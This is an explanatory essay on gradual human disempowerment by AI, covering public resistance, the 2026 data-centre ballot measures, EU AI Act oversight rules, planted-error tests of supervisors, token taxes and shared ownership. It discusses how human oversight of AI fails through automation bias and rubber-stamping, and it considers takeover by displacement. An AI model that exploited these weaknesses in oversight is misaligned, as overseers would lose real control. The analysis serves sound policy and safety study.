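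Whether a country can keep such a law depends on whether the law lowers output once or slows growth every year. A rule that lowers output once by 2% keeps the country 2% poorer than its rivals, while one that lowers annual growth by two percentage points leaves its economy half the size of theirs after about 35 years. The argument that refusal is impossible is therefore strongest against rules that slow growth, such as a ban on using AI for research.

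### Will people fight for their roles?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises forecasts of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. In these forecasts, people mostly watch as they lose influence. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would interpret what was happening, disagree about it and organise. Their interpretations could matter even if they were wrong, much as a false rumour can ruin a bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money.

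Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, who were English textile workers that broke machines in 1811–12, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The government crushed both movements, and Jedlička accepts that their direct effects were often short-lived. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots.

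Workers displaced by AI may be better placed to resist, because many are highly skilled and can organise. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that stops studios from crediting AI as a writer or making writers use it. But the studios still needed them, and writers whom AI could fully replace would have had much less bargaining power.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of very advanced AI provoke a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops, which could happen before such AI exists. If many people believed a forecast of disempowerment, their reaction might therefore prevent it from coming true.

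Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because companies that profit from replacing people could spend those profits on influencing laws and public opinion. They therefore expect resistance to fail, while Jedlička thinks it could change the outcome. His critique makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He warns that societies won't necessarily escape a technological trap just because they have escaped others, and that a failed revolt could strengthen whoever is in power. He also accepts that disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt, by which time automated police might be able to suppress it.

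### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC for this count and a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in favour of data centres. That town was Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed the development. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

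These results are evidence against a passive public, and they support Jedlička's view that people will organise. But they are weak evidence that people would keep human roles at work. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. A data centre with its own clean, cheap power supply would meet many of these objections and could still run AI that replaces these voters at work.

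A town that bans data centres can also keep using AI that runs elsewhere. The 77% isn't a national figure either, because more than half of the measures came from citizens' initiatives, which people are most likely to start where opposition is already strong.

More importantly, these voters were trying to avoid a cost, and keeping people in their roles would often require voters to accept one. Someone who votes against higher electricity bills may not vote for higher legal fees so that lawyers can keep reading contracts. The poll has a similar limitation. People can want slower progress for many reasons, including fear of fraud or extinction, and the poll doesn't show what they would give up to get it.

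The Texas election was more relevant to the question of power. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state about $3.3 billion. A local organiser said rural voters had noticed that the people closing their schools for lack of money were giving billions to data centres. Those voters were arguing about who should benefit from AI, which proposals to tax AI or share its ownership also address.

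### What the remedies could protect

Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it. Partial measures could still help people keep some of what they would otherwise lose: the task itself, their say over the result, and the wider influence that comes from being needed.

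| Measure | What it mainly protects | Who can adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Better support for supervisors | Their say, and some practice at the task | A company that can afford to work more slowly |
| A legal duty of human oversight | People's say | A country |
| AI built to work with people | The task and people's say | An AI company, if it doesn't fall behind |
| Roles reserved for people | The task, and wider influence if the role carries power | A country, if foreign competition is weak |
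| Taxes on AI use | Income, which supports wider influence | A country, at the risk of retaliation |
| Shared ownership of capital | Income, and wider influence if owners can vote | A country with money to invest |
| Indicators of human influence | Nothing directly, but they can give warning of all three losses | A company or a country |

### Helping supervisors do their job

Mitchell and colleagues want companies to design AI agents around the limits of human attention. One method is deliberate friction, which makes supervisors think before they approve something. For example, a lawyer could write down their own reading of a contract clause before seeing the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence theirs. Doing this for all four hundred clauses would mean reviewing the contracts by hand, but the lawyer could do it for twenty chosen at random. The agent could also finish a whole unit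 of work and then show the changes together, which would reduce approval fatigue.

Companies could also require supervisors to take breaks, rotate them between doing a task with AI and without it, and schedule regular practice so they keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues also want companies to drop output targets that discourage careful review, and to choose reviewers who don't benefit when an AI agent's work is approved.

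A company can test whether supervision works by planting errors in the agent's output. Airports do something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. This estimate helps the company work out whether review is worth its cost. But real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, and reviewers might start looking for the kinds of error that managers plant. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

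These measures mainly protect supervisors' say over the result. Any company that can spare the extra time can adopt them, but users may prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much. Mitchell and colleagues based most of their proposals on research into older systems and have not tested them together on AI agents. Even if all the measures worked, an alert and practised supervisor could still make the results worse by overruling an AI that was usually right.

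### Requiring oversight by law

A law can make every company in a market bear the cost of supervision, so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage. In the European Commission's current text, *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Suppliers must enable supervisors to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this two-person check for police and border control if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

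The rule doesn't apply yet. *AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment postponing the rules took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules were postponed partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines in April and August 2025.

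Article 14 also requires suppliers to help supervisors "remain aware" of automation bias. This may achieve little, since training and instructions did not prevent the bias in earlier research. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on suppliers neglects other causes, including the setting in which people use the system. For example, a supplier can warn doctors not to trust its software too much, but their hospital decides how many scans they must read in an hour.

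Green (2021) makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which reviewed 41 policy documents and found that they relied on a kind of human oversight that most research suggests people can't provide. Police in London, for instance, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges have often overridden software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

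Green argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, when sentencing. The court relied on judges to use their discretion about each score. Green thinks such rules give the public a false sense of security and shift the blame from the officials who chose the software to the staff who use it. Organisations can also avoid laws against "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve every decision without checking it.

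Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green doesn't want governments to trust algorithms without supervision, but he wants public agencies to show that their oversight works before they adopt a system. Agencies could gather some of that evidence by planting errors and counting how many their supervisors catch. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how many errors a supervisor should catch, which makes it hard to enforce.

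A country can pass a law requiring human oversight of AI without waiting for other countries to do the same. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already have similar but less specific rules. These laws can protect people's say in decisions, including when someone wants a human to reconsider a decision about them. They do little to keep people doing the work itself, though requiring a human signature gives the signer some bargaining power.

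### Building AI to work with people

AI companies could try to make people more useful instead of making AI more independent. Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta's AI laboratory, propose this for AI research in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They want to replace the goal of self-improving AI with "co-improvement", in which people and AI choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together. They point out that AI became good at coding partly because companies worked hard on it. Companies could do the same for collaboration by designing tests of how well models work with researchers and training models to do better on them.

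Weston and Foerster argue that having people and AI do research together would be faster and safer than automating research completely. It would be faster because people and AI are good at different things, and safer because people could steer the work at every step. If they are right about speed, no law is needed to keep people in research, because companies that kept their researchers would overtake those that didn't.

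Weston and Foerster offer no experiment to support the claim about speed. Other evidence suggests it could be true for now, since people still seem better at choosing problems while AI is better at choosing experiments. But Weston and Foerster also expect AI to "outpace us in more and more dimensions", and expect successful co-improvement to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. They hope people will always be needed in decisions, but they don't explain what people would contribute once AI was better at every part of the research.

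Safety would then be the only reason to collaborate, and a company that kept people involved might fall behind one that didn't. Training AI to collaborate is also slow, because testing collaboration takes researchers' time, whereas a computer can check in seconds whether code runs. While it lasts, though, co-improvement protects more than most remedies do, because researchers would keep both part of the work and a real say over what AI becomes.

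### Reserving decisions for people

A law can also reserve a role for people even if AI would perform it better. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues for reserving important government decisions for people, because they lose the ability to deliberate if they stop practising it. Sahoo accepts that this would make government less efficient.

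Judges are a good example because their role carries power. A human judge can refuse to jail a government's opponents, just as soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Reserving a few thousand such posts for humans could protect society's influence more than reserving a million jobs in shops. Oregon reserved a job with little power in 1951, when it banned drivers from pumping their own petrol. Attendants kept their task but gained little influence. The state refused a cheap and convenient practice for 72 years, until it lifted the ban in 2023, but nothing very important depended on it.

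Reserving decisions for people can harm those the decisions affect. Suppose human judges wrongly jail five defendants in a hundred and AI would wrongly jail three. Keeping human judges would then send two more innocent people to jail for every hundred defendants. A reserved role can also become a formality if judges sign rulings that AI has written. Courts could require judges to record a decision before they see the AI's recommendation, but this would take more time and more judges.

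A country can keep human judges in its criminal courts with little worry about foreign competition, since defendants can't choose to be tried abroad. Commercial courts with human judges might lose business to faster ones, because companies can often choose where to settle disputes. Human soldiers may be the most important check on a government, but a country that insisted on them could lose a war against an enemy with faster automated weapons. Keeping human soldiers would probably require an agreement between rival countries.

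Sahoo also simulated the effect of governments using more conventional remedies, such as letting people challenge AI decisions. With these remedies, the simulated population became unable to recover control after 25 to 35 years, compared with 15 to 20 years without them. The paper is short and speculative, and its figures reflect the model's assumptions, not measurements of real institutions.

### Taxing the use of AI

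Reserved roles can't provide an income for everyone if AI does most of the work. Taxes on pay can't fund that income either, because if workers receive only 6% of national income, those taxes can't raise more than that 6%. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez therefore recommend research on a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count when they bill customers. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe ten cents to the government of the customer's country, even if the company moved its computers abroad.

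The tax would be hard to collect. An AI company could under-report its tokens, and outsiders can't yet check the count reliably without access to the model. Irwin and his co-authors suggest that cloud companies could keep independent records, and that governments could charge a standard amount for each type of model if the records looked wrong. Someone who ran a free model on their own computers would have no bill to tax. Governments might then need a register of advanced chips, which would greatly increase surveillance.

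The tax would also do less to protect jobs than it might seem. *Position* recommends taxing only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An accounting firm that replaced its staff with AI agents would therefore pay no tax on the tokens the agents used. Taxing business use would give companies more reason to keep people, but would also make useful automation more expensive.

A token tax could pay for benefits that protect people from poverty, but it wouldn't directly give them influence. A government that relied on it for revenue might even need its citizens less, as some oil states do. One country could introduce the tax alone, but the United States might threaten tariffs in response, as it has over European taxes on digital services. *Position* suggests that groups of countries act together. It also recommends passing the law before governments lose their reason to look after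 citizens, but delaying the tax or phasing it in until AI has transformed the economy.

### Sharing ownership

Governments could instead give people a share of AI's profits as owners. Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's payment, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he had the power to do so. Residents could still vote and argued fiercely about the dividend, but they had no secure right to it.

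Shares in each person's own name would be harder for a government to withhold. But if people can sell their shares, they may soon have none. In 1992, the Russian government distributed vouchers to citizens to privatise state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling shares to pay for an emergency.

Dividends alone don't give people much influence over companies, so the design also has to settle who votes. In 1976 Sweden's main trade union federation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner that aimed at control. Large companies would have given new shares worth 20% of their annual profits to funds that workers' representatives controlled. If a company's profits were 10% of its value each year, the funds' holding would have grown so that after *n* years the original owners had

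1 / 1.02ⁿ

of the shares. The funds would have owned half the company after about 35 years. Business owners fought the plan, the government introduced a much weaker version in the 1980s, and its successor abolished that in the early 1990s.

Shared ownership addresses the loss of wider influence more directly than a tax does, provided ordinary people control the votes. Otherwise, union officials or fund managers might become the new elite. A country without AI companies can still buy shares in foreign ones, as Norway's oil fund does. But poor countries may not have the money, and a foreign government could restrict the voting rights or tax the dividends.

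### Measuring influence before it disappears

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to track how much influence people still have. In the economy, they would measure AI's share of national income separately from the shares of workers and owners. They would also measure how many major company decisions AI mainly makes and how much money it spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring what share of the most popular material is made by people. In politics, they would follow AI's role in policymaking, courts and security forces, and use the complexity of new laws as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

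Some of these measures could be misleading. Laws can become too complicated for most people to understand for reasons unrelated to AI. A decision can also be recorded as human because a minister signed it, even if the minister never considered rejecting the AI's advice. It would be more revealing to count how often officials overrule AI and check whether the institution then does what they decided. But a low count might simply mean that the AI's advice was good.

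Directly testing whether people could take back control would avoid some of these problems. A tax office could work without AI for one week a year and record how much of its normal work the staff completed. If the figure fell from 80% to 30% over five years, the country would be losing its ability to manage without AI, even if the office worked well the rest of the time. A single office or company could start such a test on its own.

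The result would matter only if someone acted on it. A law could set the response in advance, for example by requiring the office to hire and train people whenever the figure fell below half. Such a law would be easiest to pass while the figure was still high and the rule cost nothing. Later governments could still relax it once it became expensive, and the EU has postponed its oversight rules for high-risk AI before they took effect.
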